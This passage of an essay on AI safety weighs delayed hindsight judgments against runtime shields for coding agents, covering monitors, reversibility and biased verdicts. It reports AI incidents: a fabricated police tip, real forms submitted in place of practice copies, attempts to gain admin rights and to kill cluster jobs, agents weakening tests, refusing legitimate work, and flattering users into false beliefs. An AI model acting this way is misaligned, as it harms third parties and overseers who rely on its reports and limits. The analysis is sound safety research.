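The last row is the most interesting for premise 4. The shield ran each action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the result instead of forecasting it. The agent was no safer than with ordinary forecasts. An action's immediate result doesn't show what the agent will do next or what will happen much later.

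In one household run, the gate correctly blocked a dangerous action but later allowed it. An agent wanted to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked it and recommended switching the strip off first. The agent tried, but the simulation didn't allow it to. When the agent proposed pouring again, the forecaster rated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, and the agent poured the water with the strip still on.

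### Choosing a better action

Given these experiments, training has a smaller advantage over a shield than premise 4 claims. Both a policy and a shield can learn from past verdicts, and both must act before the outcome is known. But training can change what the agent proposes, while a shield can only refuse a proposed edit or, in some designs, replace it.

In the earlier example, a quick patch earned 1.0 and had a 0.30 chance of being a violation, while a refactor earned 0.8 and had a 0.05 chance. The trained policy patched 20% of the time, which earned 0.84 on average and just met the bound of 0.10. Suppose the company leaves the agent untrained, so that it always proposes a patch first, and adds a shield that has learned the same risks.

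If the shield blocks every patch and the agent has no other idea, nothing gets done. If the agent responds to each block by proposing the refactor, it earns 0.8 with a violation rate of 0.05. The shield could also let some patches through at random, up to the bound:

| How often the agent proposes the refactor after a block | Shield blocks every patch | Shield blocks just enough to meet the bound |
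|---|---|---|
| Never | Reward 0, violation rate 0 | Reward 0.33, violation rate 0.10 |
| Half the time | Reward 0.40, violation rate 0.025 | Reward 0.56, violation rate 0.10 |
| Always | Reward 0.80, violation rate 0.05 | Reward 0.84, violation rate 0.10 |

In the bottom right cell, the shield lets through one patch in five and does exactly as well as training. Premise 4 is false for an agent like that, if we ignore the time it wastes on blocked proposals. For an agent that never proposes the refactor, training can more than double the reward at the same violation rate. This requires an example of a refactor, which an engineer can supply.

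It therefore matters a lot how often real agents recover from a block, which *LEANGUARD* (2026) measured for five tool-using models under a shield with formally checked rules. After a bare refusal, agents found an acceptable way to perform 5.5% of the denied actions. When the shield explained which requirement was missing, such as a confirmation from the user, this rose to 9.1%. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could easily be chance. Without an explanation, agents often repeated the blocked call. The smallest model made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions.

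These rates make recovery look harder than it is, because some denied actions have no acceptable version. More capable agents may also do better. Anthropic reports that when the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand. Anthropic doesn't say how often Claude recovers by itself.

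A shield can make recovery more likely by giving the agent feedback it can use. *ToolSafe* (2026) found that a shield which ended the run as soon as it detected an attack noticeably reduced the number of benign tasks completed. Feedback that let the agent continue improved both safety and completion. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the agent can give up on a flagged action or revise it, and the shield checks the revision. In one SafePred case, an agent was about to corrupt a file while fixing a security hole in a database query. The shield told the agent which two lines to remove and what kind of query to write instead, and the agent fixed the hole correctly.

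In that case the shield did a good part of the agent's work. To replace a patch with a refactor on its own, it would have to analyze the billing module and write the new code. That would make it a second coding agent, and a company that trained it to write better refactors would be training a policy, even if the company still called it a shield.

A shield's refusal can also come too late. Suppose the patch takes five edits, and only the fifth, which copies a tax table, looks risky. If the shield blocks that edit, the agent has to undo the first four or leave the patch unfinished. A trained policy could have chosen the refactor before writing anything. The company could have the shield check the agent's plan as well as each edit. People seem to find plans easier to question than single steps. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval,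 but only 3% of requests to run a particular action.

Written rules can also change an agent's proposals without retraining the agent. *AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026) condenses 461 failed runs by coding agents, in which reviewers had identified the bad action, into 15 rules. Each rule states when it applies, what to avoid, any exceptions and what to do instead. For example, if a test exposes a bug, the agent should fix the code rather than weaken the test, unless the task is to correct the test. Before the agent acts, it loads the rules relevant to its current instruction, but nothing blocks it if it ignores them.

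On 100 new tasks, each run three times, the rules cut the share of runs with abnormal behavior from 69.0% to 26.7% and raised the share completed successfully from 21.7% to 35.0%. All the runs used the same repository and a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and every task contained a deliberate trap, so the effect on ordinary work could be much smaller. Dai and Wang also found that the agent sometimes refused legitimate work.

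This is a challenge to the argument for training, and premise 4 does not account for it. A company could add "refactor the billing module before adding a new tax rule" to the agent's instructions on the day of the verdict and get some of the benefit of a better policy without changing the model's weights. Training still seems better for lessons that are hard to put into words, such as the small differences in error handling that Patel and colleagues found. With training, there is also no written rule that the agent must retrieve and might overlook.

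### What a shield adds to a trained policy

A company can use both, and there are good reasons to keep a shield after training. One reason is that a policy can lose what it has learned. Saunders and colleagues also tried penalizing violations in their games without blocking them. The agents learned to avoid most violations but never stopped committing them completely.

To find out why, the researchers counted how often a trained Pong agent still attempted a violation. It attempted one in about 1.2% of games during continued training. When they stopped training and had the agent always pick its most probable action, the attempts stopped. The agent had been forgetting to avoid the zone as it practiced other things, and had to relearn it. Frequent retraining on new coding tasks could weaken what a model had learned about maintainability in the same way, while a separate shield would still apply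 it.

A shield adds less when the policy is working as intended. Unless the shield has more information than the policy or more time to read the code, it can't predict which refactors will go wrong, and it mainly catches actions that the policy shouldn't have proposed.

Agents still propose such actions. Anthropic describes three that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs, and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs running on hundreds of graphics processors. In the third, it needed permission to read billing data but tried to get full administrative control. All three problems are visible when the agent acts, so a shield can detect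 them more easily than poor maintainability.

Replacing a shield is also easier than changing a policy. The Pong classifier blocked every violation by agents it had never seen, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone. A company could therefore keep its shield when it switches to a new model, or put one around a rented model that it cannot retrain. It should still test the shield on the new agent, which may make mistakes that the old one never made.

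Anthropic strengthened its classifier without retraining the agent. The company had the safety organization Apollo Research look for attacks that got past the classifier, then gave the classifier more information about the code and data it was protecting. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. A company that learns of a dangerous kind of edit could make a similar change at once, while still collecting the verdicts needed to retrain the agent.

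## Harm done before the judgment arrives

While a company waits for verdicts, its agent keeps making the same mistakes. Premise 5 is that the company can bear the resulting harm. Whether it can depends on how many violations accumulate and how bad a single one can be, and the company has some control over both.

### Counting the violations

Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 edits a day and 2% of them, or 20 a day, break the limit. Engineers take 30 days to judge an edit, and retraining takes another 7. By the time the first corrected model arrives, the agents have committed 20 × 37 = 740 violations.

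Faster retraining would help only a little. If the company could retrain in five hours, as Cursor does, the count would still be about 604. Cutting the wait for a verdict from 30 days to 10 would bring it down to 340.

The first corrected model also may not be very good, because it has learned from verdicts on only one day's edits, which contain about 20 violations. If the company waited for verdicts on ten days of edits, the model would have about 200 violations to learn from, but it would arrive nine days later, after about 180 more violations.

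A shield works from the first day. One that catches 60% of the 740 violations would let 296 through. If it also wrongly blocked 5% of the 980 acceptable edits each day, it would make 1,813 false blocks in 37 days, or about four for every violation it stopped.

Over a longer period, training can make up for its slow start. Suppose the corrected model breaks the limit in 0.5% of its edits:

| Total violations | By day 37 | By day 185 | By day 365 |
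|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 740 | 3,700 | 7,300 |
| Shield only | 296 | 1,480 | 2,920 |
| Training only | 740 | 1,480 | 2,380 |
| Both | 296 | 592 | 952 |

Training alone catches up with the shield on day 185 and does better after that. The last row is probably too favorable, because it assumes the shield still catches 60% of violations after training has removed the more obvious ones. Even so, the delay seems to justify running a shield in the meantime, though it is a weak reason to give up on training.

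The table treats all violations as equally bad, though, and the company may care much more about the worst one than about the total.

### When no single decision matters much

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions and care only about its average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. In such a situation, an AI may do badly for a while on an unfamiliar kind of task, but retraining on the new cases corrects it before it does much harm. Developers therefore don't have to anticipate every difficult case, and their main problem is to find a training signal that rewards the right behavior.

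He states the goal in terms of three quantities:

- T is the number of decisions the agent makes.
- ρ is the most that one decision can cost, meaning the largest difference in expected utility between two choices if the agent behaves well ever after.
- k is the latency, the number of decisions between an action and the first deployed model that has trained on it.

The goal is for the agent's total utility to come within

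O(ρk√T)

of what an aligned model would achieve. The O means that the gap is at most some constant times ρk√T when T is large. Spread over T decisions, the average gap is at most that constant times ρk/√T, so it halves whenever the number of decisions quadruples.

Suppose each day's edits count as one decision, so that k is 37, and the constant is 1. If the agent made the worst possible choice every day, the company's total loss would be ρT. The bound of 37ρ√T is smaller than this only when √T is more than 37, that is, after 37² = 1,369 days, or nearly four years. If verdicts and retraining took one day each, k would be 2 and the bound would fall below ρT after four days. Real training may do much better than the bound guarantees, but a long delay greatly weakens that guarantee.

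The argument for the bound assumes that training can compute exactly how much worse one decision is than another. It also assumes a convex loss, which means that steadily reducing the error always leads to the lowest possible error. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, but Christiano expects a similar result as long as training can easily find an aligned model.

He acknowledges that the best decision may depend on facts that give no feedback for years, a caveat that matters most for hard-to-measure limits. Developers then have to settle, he says, for the weaker goal of doing as well as an aligned model in expectation, given what people believe at the time. The agent could still do worse on the events that actually happen. If verdicts took two years, the same calculation would give a bound that becomes meaningful only after almost 1,500 years.

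ρ is also easy to underestimate, because it includes everything that follows from a decision. A clumsy function might cost an engineer an hour. A badly chosen format for customer records could cost months if hundreds of later edits depend on it, even if all of those edits are flawless. So a codebase can be low-stakes for most edits and high-stakes for a few.

Low stakes don't guarantee a good outcome. Christiano points out that a situation can get worse through many small steps that people don't understand. Retraining corrects this only if someone can eventually recognize the steps as bad.

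### When one failure is too many

In Christiano's 2016 model, learning with catastrophes, a catastrophe is an event so bad that people won't accept it even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. An agent that causes one in the real world has failed, whatever it does afterward. Christiano therefore measures an agent by its chance of causing a catastrophe and by the reward it earns if it doesn't.

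Here a company cannot wait for real violations and learn from them. But the slow expert judge can review invented cases, so training can start before the agent takes any real action. The judge marks a case as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in a situation people could reasonably expect it to handle.

If the developers have unlimited access to the judge, they can run the agent in every possible situation before each real task. If they find a catastrophe, they add the case to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again. Once they find none, the agent can begin the task. This process eventually ends if the agent is good at learning and some policy exists that never causes a catastrophe in any situation.

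The obvious problem is the number of situations. If forty yes-or-no facts describe a situation, there are about 1.1 trillion possible situations. Christiano's more practical version uses a second AI, the adversary, which invents situations and earns a reward when the agent fails. If the adversary tries N times and can't make the agent fail, the developers let the agent do the real task.

An adversarial search for failures is limited by the adversary's skill. Suppose the agent fails in one situation out of 10,000, and the adversary picks situations at random. In 1,000 attempts, the adversary has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day would then cause a catastrophe about every ten days. A skilled adversary would search better, but it could still miss a whole type of failure.

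Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried a version of this on a small problem. Daniel Ziegler, who led the work, described it in the 2022 AXRP podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. A language model continued fan fiction stories one sentence at a time, and the "catastrophe" was any sentence in which someone suffered a new injury. Contractors wrote passages meant to fool a classifier, and its score showed them whether they were getting closer. Another language model rewrote the successful passages in many ways, and people checked the results. The researchers then trained the classifier on the passages it had missed.

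Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing." The classifier got better at resisting the kinds of attack it had trained on, but he thought other kinds would probably still work. Training on the attacks didn't make it measurably more reliable on ordinary stories.

He wants to put the judge's work into training for a reason close to the general argument for training. Good oversight might require many people or many runs of an AI system, which is too expensive to repeat for every action after deployment. But his team trained only the classifier, not the model that wrote the stories. The classifier acted as a shield, rejecting sentences until the model produced an acceptable one. Slow judgments of invented cases can therefore improve a shield as well as a policy. Other learned shields use labels of past harm in a similar way.

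Invented cases give the expert enough time, but no real events follow them. If someone invents the later events too, the verdict relies on simulated hindsight, which is only as good as the simulation. The method therefore suits violations that an expert can recognize from the record alone, such as an agent sending patient data to an outside address. Christiano warns that even then, a powerful AI might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a human judge. He suggests that people working with AI should do the judging, and that together they should be more capable than the system in training.

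### Undoing the harm

A company can move closer to a low-stakes situation by making actions reversible. If it can undo an edit completely, the edit does little harm beyond what occurs before the undo.

In *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people often find it much easier to check the result of an action than to check the action in advance. Their early system therefore runs the action first and lets the user reverse it. Before deleting an email, for example, it could save a copy. For actions that can't be undone, they proposed limiting the possible damage. An assistant that might email the wrong person could be allowed to read messages but not send them. The user has to decide which risks are acceptable. For instance, a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but refuse to give the system access to their bank account.

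*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three conditions for undoing something exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

One paper rates 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, it puts 115 (57%) in the least recoverable class. These draft ratings are based on the broadest thing each tool can do, so many individual calls will be easier to reverse. But a review of 148 ratings by Sufi, with AI help, moved 67 to a less recoverable class and only 6 to a more recoverable one.

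Delay makes undoing harder because other people keep working. In tests on small text files, Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy after someone else had added to the file, which brought back the original text but erased the newer work. Merging the versions kept both the original text and the newer work when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping changes unresolved. The problem is larger in the billing module. Version control still has the code from before the bad patch, but restoring it after 300 later edits could break much of what engineers have built since.

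The saved copy also has to be kept until the judgment arrives. If a company keeps database backups for 14 days but takes 30 days to discover a mistake, it will already have deleted the backups made before the mistake.

Saving copies may not let a company drop many of its other checks. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary agent runs from two benchmarks and counted how often their gate would have required a person's approval. Saving a copy first reduced the count from 1,904 to 1,903. A coding agent should benefit more, since most of its actions are file edits, and the benchmark agents rarely made edits that qualified.

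### Holding effects back

Another way to limit the harm is to delay an action's effects until someone or something has checked them. Ligatti and colleagues studied monitors of this kind theoretically, and Chen, Dong and colleagues built a system that does this for language-model agents (*Cordon*, 2026). The system makes file changes in a temporary copy and holds messages and other outward-facing actions in an outbox. At the end of the task, it checks everything together, then either applies the file changes and releases the outbox or discards both.

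In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them, and prepares a message to the team on call. Each step is routine, but the message could leak the key. Cordon tracks the sources of each result, so it can connect the message to the logs before the message goes out.

The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows in which the agent would violate policy. Cordon stopped all 45 violations before they took effect, while the researchers' adaptations of existing defenses stopped 14. Tasks also took about a quarter less time with Cordon than with ordinary execution, not counting waits for human approval. This is strong evidence that a shield works better when it can judge a whole task, at least for violations that are visible by the end of the task. Cordon would still release a billing edit whose problems appear only after months of use.

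Once Cordon releases a message, it can only keep records that help people audit the effect or compensate for it with a new action. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification. It classes a completed financial settlement as irreversible, and describes an interface that shows users which steps a rollback will not reverse. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that any rule allowing an action with outside effects also state how to compensate for those effects. It acknowledges that some effects have no remedy, and that compensation gets harder when several agents' actions are interleaved.

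According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), a developer can always remove something from an agent's context but can only partly reverse the agent's effects on the world. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them. They also warn that a restored agent may repeat a payment it has already made.

When a judgment arrives late, good records may be as useful as the ability to undo an action. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends linking every effect an agent has on the outside world to the records that justified it. If one of those records later turns out to be wrong, the company running the agent can find all the effects that depended on it. Few researchers have built anything like this. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey had any rollback mechanism.

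A company could also use reversibility to decide which actions need a shield. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that scores how reversible an action is before it runs. Suppose 200 of the company's 1,000 daily actions are scored as hard to undo, and 2% of the actions in each group are violations. Over 37 days, 148 violations would be hard to undo and 592 would be easier to undo.

If the shield checks only the 200 risky actions, it lets through about 59 of the 148 violations. It makes about 363 false blocks instead of 1,813 at the same 5% error rate. The 592 other violations go ahead, and the company repairs them when the verdicts arrive. This seems better than shielding everything or nothing if the score is accurate and repairs are still cheap after 30 days, which they may not be for edits that others build on.

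### A false tip to the police

A judgment can be late even when all the evidence is available at once. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude filled in and submitted the form.

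The dates come from the police department's account in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*:

| Date | Days since the tip | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | 0 | Claude submits the tip |
| September 28 | 72 | Anthropic discovers it and stops the test |
| October 7 | 81 | Anthropic tells the police |
| October 9 | 83 | Anthropic publishes its report |

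Claude wrote in the tip that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. Anthropic judged from the transcript that Claude was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

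The transcript already contained what a reviewer needed on the day of the tip. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Anthropic found the problem during a review of old transcripts, which it had begun in July after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The 72-day delay was therefore the time it took anyone to notice, and a company could shorten such a delay by reviewing transcripts sooner. A shield might even have prevented the tip if someone had thought to check for fabricated witness statements, which are fairly easy to recognize before they are sent.

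Anthropic could not undo the submission and could only inform the police. The harm was small because the tip ended up in the spam folder and never reached investigators, not because of Anthropic's precautions. The police still called the two-month delay "unacceptable."

The same report shows that a practice environment can fail too. In another case, an unreleased model was supposed to work on a practice copy of a government form. According to Search Engine Journal, the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form.

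Anthropic acted before it had a retrained model. It stopped the test when it discovered the tip, and later cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the company had also built tools to detect and block this kind of behavior, according to Engadget, and was changing its training to make it less likely. In the example of the 740 violations, stopping the affected work at the first verdict would have kept the total to 600. A company can stop a test more easily than a product its customers rely on.

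On the day Anthropic published its report, US officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify those affected by such incidents (Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). In the Philadelphia case, 72 days passed before the discovery and another nine before the notice, so a faster notice could have shortened the delay by at most nine days.

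## Hindsight judgments that are missing or mistaken

A company that waits six months for a verdict may never get one, or may get a wrong one. Premise 6, that the hindsight judgment is sound, can fail because a shield blocked the action and left no outcome to judge, because luck decided the outcome, because the damage went unnoticed, or because the action changed the person who judges it.

### Blocked actions have no outcomes

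A court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant on bail. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes how this makes it hard to evaluate an algorithm that would decide whom to release. The records contain outcomes only for the people judges chose to release, who are not a random sample, so the records alone can't show how well the algorithm would do if it released some of the people the judges jailed.

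A shield creates the same gap. In the earlier example of 100 pasted copies of validation code, 40 touched rules that someone planned to change soon. Suppose the shield blocks those 40:

| Pasted copies | Number | Violations | What the company observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 40 | 24 | Nothing |
| Allowed | 60 | 6 | A violation rate of 10% |
| All | 100 | 30 | Only the 60 allowed copies |

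A policy trained on these outcomes learns that pasting goes wrong 10% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. If the company then removed the shield because pasting looked fairly safe, violations per 100 proposals would rise from 6 to 30. The shield can't correct its own mistakes either, because no outcome will ever show that the 16 edits it wrongly blocked were acceptable.

Repeated retraining doesn't necessarily help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which each new model trains only on the cases that the previous model accepted. All of those cases turn out well, so training moves the model to the most extreme setting available, with no rejected cases in the data to counteract this.

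Statisticians usually correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the cases it underrepresents. If a shield allows one in ten edits of some kind, training can count each allowed edit ten times. But De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that such corrections often fail here, even when the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. For instance, if a shield blocks every edit of some kind, training has no allowed edits of that kind to weight more heavily.

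The problem gets harder if the shield used information missing from the records, such as the list of planned work. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that the data may then only narrow the answer to a range.

The most direct remedy is to let a few blocked edits through at random. Out of 1,000 pasted copies, the shield would block 400. If it allows a random 5% of those, 20 go through, and about 12 turn out to be violations. Each of those 20 represents 20 of the 400, so the company estimates 240 violations among them. Adding the 60 violations among the 600 edits the shield would allow normally gives 300 in 1,000, the correct rate of 30%.

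Letting some blocked edits through at random allows 12 violations that the shield would have stopped, and the 20 verdicts still leave the estimate for blocked edits uncertain by about 21 percentage points in either direction. A company might accept this for code it can easily repair, but it couldn't release patient records at random to check whether the shield was right to block them.

*The Selective Labels Problem* describes another method, called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose the company assigns edits at random to a lenient shield, which allows 90 out of 100, and a strict one, which allows 70. To test a new shield, the company has it reject 20 of the 90 edits that the lenient shield allowed. It then compares the violations among the remaining 70 with those among the 70 that the strict shield allowed. All these edits have known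 outcomes. The method can't test a shield more lenient than the most lenient one already in use.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose learning from cases on which experts consistently agree. If engineers always reject a certain kind of edit, training can treat it as a violation even when no outcome is observed. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested this idea in simulations based on a child maltreatment hotline, where outcomes exist only for the reports that staff decide to pursue. The method did better than the alternatives except in its known failure mode. If all the experts share a mistake, training would treat it as a fact, and no outcome would contradict it.

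After a shield blocks an edit, an engineer can still spend a day reading it. The company can still judge the edit with time and expertise, but without the evidence that later events would have provided.

Training can also stop new verdicts on patches from coming in, if the policy learns never to patch. A shield that blocks every patch has the same effect. The trained policy in the earlier example would still produce verdicts, because it patched 20% of the time.

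### Good decisions that end badly

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. An operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

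The researchers asked eight of the students whether the outcome should affect their ratings. Seven said it should not, but those seven still showed the bias.

Someone might suspect that a real physician knew more than the story mentioned, so another experiment used simple gambles. A man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

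People also overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes experiments in which students read about an unfamiliar event, such as a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and judged how likely each of four endings had been. Students who read that Britain had won gave a British victory a 57.2% chance, compared with 33.8% among those who didn't know the ending.

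In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, students judged an ending more likely if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. When he asked students to answer as if they didn't know the ending, the average increase was still 9.2 points.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat this work, with 890 participants, and two failures. The bias is probably real, because the successful study was large, but how strong the bias is remains uncertain.

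Bad luck matters less in training if there are many verdicts, because it averages out. Baron and Hershey accept this use of outcomes. They write that a series of similar decisions can teach people the odds, but a single outcome can't show whether a single decision was good.

The engineer needs to consider more than the outcome when she decides whether an edit was careless. Going by outcomes alone, she would condemn the 5% of refactors that happened to cause trouble and approve the 70% of pasted copies that happened not to. The agent would still learn over hundreds of edits that pasting is riskier, but over three or four it could easily learn the opposite.

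### Language models that learn from bad luck

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tests how 11 language models respond to a single unlucky result. Each of 256 invented tasks offered two tools. One had worked in 80% to 93% of its recorded runs, and the other in 50% to 70%. In the most relevant case, an agent chose the better tool and it failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this run, and a new session of the same model read the lesson and the full record of both tools before choosing a tool for the next run.

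When the models read the lesson, they chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note. Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Some of these choices may have been reasonable. The effect was about four times larger when the record didn't state that failures were independent, since a recent failure could then mean that the tool had broken.

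The original instructions told the model to work out why the run had failed, which suggests that the agent did something wrong. Nakayashiki added a note to judge the decision only on what was known before the outcome, which lowered the rate to 7.5%. Using one neutral instruction after both successes and failures, with the option of changing nothing, lowered it to 3.1%. A company's review form should probably also include the option of changing nothing.

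The experiment covers written lessons, not training, and each lesson came from one run. Nakayashiki also cites a study by Almeida and colleagues in which language models showed much larger hindsight effects than people did when judging legal responsibility. A company that replaces its engineers with a model judge may therefore not remove the bias.

### Judging what was knowable

The usual reply is that a judge should rate a decision by what the agent could have known. *M3-BENCH* (2026), which tests how agents behave in games, gives its model judge only the information available at the time of each decision.

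Withholding the later information seems safer than asking the judge to ignore it. The students in Fischhoff's experiments mostly failed to ignore it, and Liu, Wei and colleagues found in *ExAnte* that language models often use later knowledge even when given an explicit cutoff date.

The case description can also reveal the answer. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compared the patient descriptions used in medical benchmarks with the structured records available when the patients arrived at the emergency department. The descriptions made diagnosis much easier for language models, seemingly in part because of hindsight in the text.

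A complete file can also make the right questions look obvious. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), models diagnosed patients from three pieces of evidence. They were right 33.1% of the time when they had to request the evidence without knowing what it would show, and 73.5% of the time when they could see the whole case before picking the three pieces. A reviewer with the whole file could easily blame an agent for missing a clue it had no reason to look for.

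Later evidence is a main reason to delay judgment, but a judge who sees only what the agent saw can't use it. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) evaluates medical AI with two separate reviews. One judges each decision relative to when the system made it. The other has access to later evidence and checks whether the system invented facts or relied on results that weren't available yet, but doesn't rate the quality of the care.

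The company could do something similar by judging each new edit by its learned risk instead of its own result. In the earlier example, a patch had a 0.30 chance of being a violation and a refactor had a 0.05 chance. If both were available, an engineer could call the patch a poor choice and the refactor a good one, however each turned out. The company would still need later evidence to estimate those risks.

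A judge who looks only at outcomes can make a limit impossible to obey, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Christiano's model of catastrophes. If the environment can do anything, then for any outcome the judge would condemn, some environment produces it whatever the agent does, so no policy is safe in every environment. The developers have to restrict what the environment can do, or the judge has to consider whether it was knowable that the agent's actions would cause harm.

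The same problem can arise with a bound on the average. Suppose failures at a payment company disrupt billing in 3% of tasks, whatever the agent does, and the judge counts each one as a violation. If the bound is 2%, no policy can meet it. The multiplier λ, which sets the penalty for a violation during training, then rises every round without limit. Eventually the agent will give up any amount of useful work to avoid the few violations it can influence.

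### Damage that nobody notices

If nobody notices a violation, the records count the edit as acceptable. Suppose reviewers notice every bad refactor but only a third of bad patches. A patch then appears to have a 0.10 chance of being a violation, when the true chance is 0.30. That meets the company's bound of 0.10, so training would have the agent patch every time. The agent would appear to respect the bound while committing violations three times as often as the bound allows.

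Checking before the action works better than hindsight for some damage of this kind. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, describes an agent that asks to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file. If someone has added a line near the top since the agent read the file, the edit overwrites the wrong lines and the editing tool reports success. Althoubi argues that later checks can easily miss this. A test passes if it doesn't cover the damaged code, a reviewer may overlook a subtle error, and nobody undoes an edit that seems to have worked.

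He wrote down the correct result of each of 640 edits, then tested them on 224 Python files. After a one-line shift, edits that used line numbers silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits that quoted the code they were replacing, and required an exact match, never silently corrupted a file. If the quoted code wasn't there, the edit failed with an error and the agent could try again.

Althoubi then built a guard that refuses an edit if the quoted code is too short or matches more than one place. It accepts an inexact match only if its similarity score is at least 0.90 and at least 0.20 higher than the next-best match's score. In 8,320 trials, the guard let through one silent error, but it also refused many edits. After the files had changed, it correctly applied 51% of single edits, compared with 98% for a looser method that made more silent errors.

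This reverses premise 1 for misplaced edits. The guard can compare the quoted code with the file before the edit runs, but afterward the file may look like ordinary code. However, Althoubi created the shifts artificially and didn't measure how often real agents cause this damage. The guard also can't detect a bad edit that is correctly placed, so it doesn't help with maintainability.

His claim that later checks miss silent damage is also too broad, because whether a check catches the damage depends largely on what the checker reads. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in runs from a simulated customer-support desk. In one type of fault, the agent refunded the correct amount without first checking whether the customer was eligible, and its final reply was the same as in a proper run.

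A language model that read only the request and the reply could not tell these runs from clean ones. When told to check every step, the same model caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs. It was much worse at noticing the four promises that Mohammadi had inserted into the replies, catching one every time but the other three only once in 42 runs.

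A company could plant known violations among ordinary edits to find out how many its reviewers miss. It would also need to include edits known to be clean, to check how often reviewers flag those. The model that read only the replies seemed to catch between 34% and 76% of faults it could not have seen, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged clean runs just as often.

Suppose the reviewers flag 40% of the planted violations, 2% of the clean edits, and 9.6% of the agent's real edits. The true violation rate v then satisfies

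0.40v + 0.02(1 − v) = 0.096

which gives v = 0.20, about twice the share that the reviewers flagged. The estimate is good only if the planted violations are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

### Judges changed by the action

Sometimes an action changes the person who later judges it, as with the users who rated conversations highly after Claude had encouraged a false belief. A coding agent can similarly influence its reviewers, because it may write the edit descriptions, documentation and some of the tests they rely on. After six months of reading its code, they may also come to see thirty copies of the same function as normal. Training on their verdicts would then reward the agent partly for lowering their standards.

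Asking the engineers whether their standards have changed may not reveal much. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, if they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had.

A written record of the engineers' earlier judgments is more reliable. Before deploying the agent, the company could have them judge a set of sample edits, and mix those samples into later reviews. If the engineers start approving edits they once rejected, their standards have shifted, though perhaps for good reasons. The company could also use a reviewer from another team who hasn't read the agent's explanations, and who would be more independent but know less about the code.

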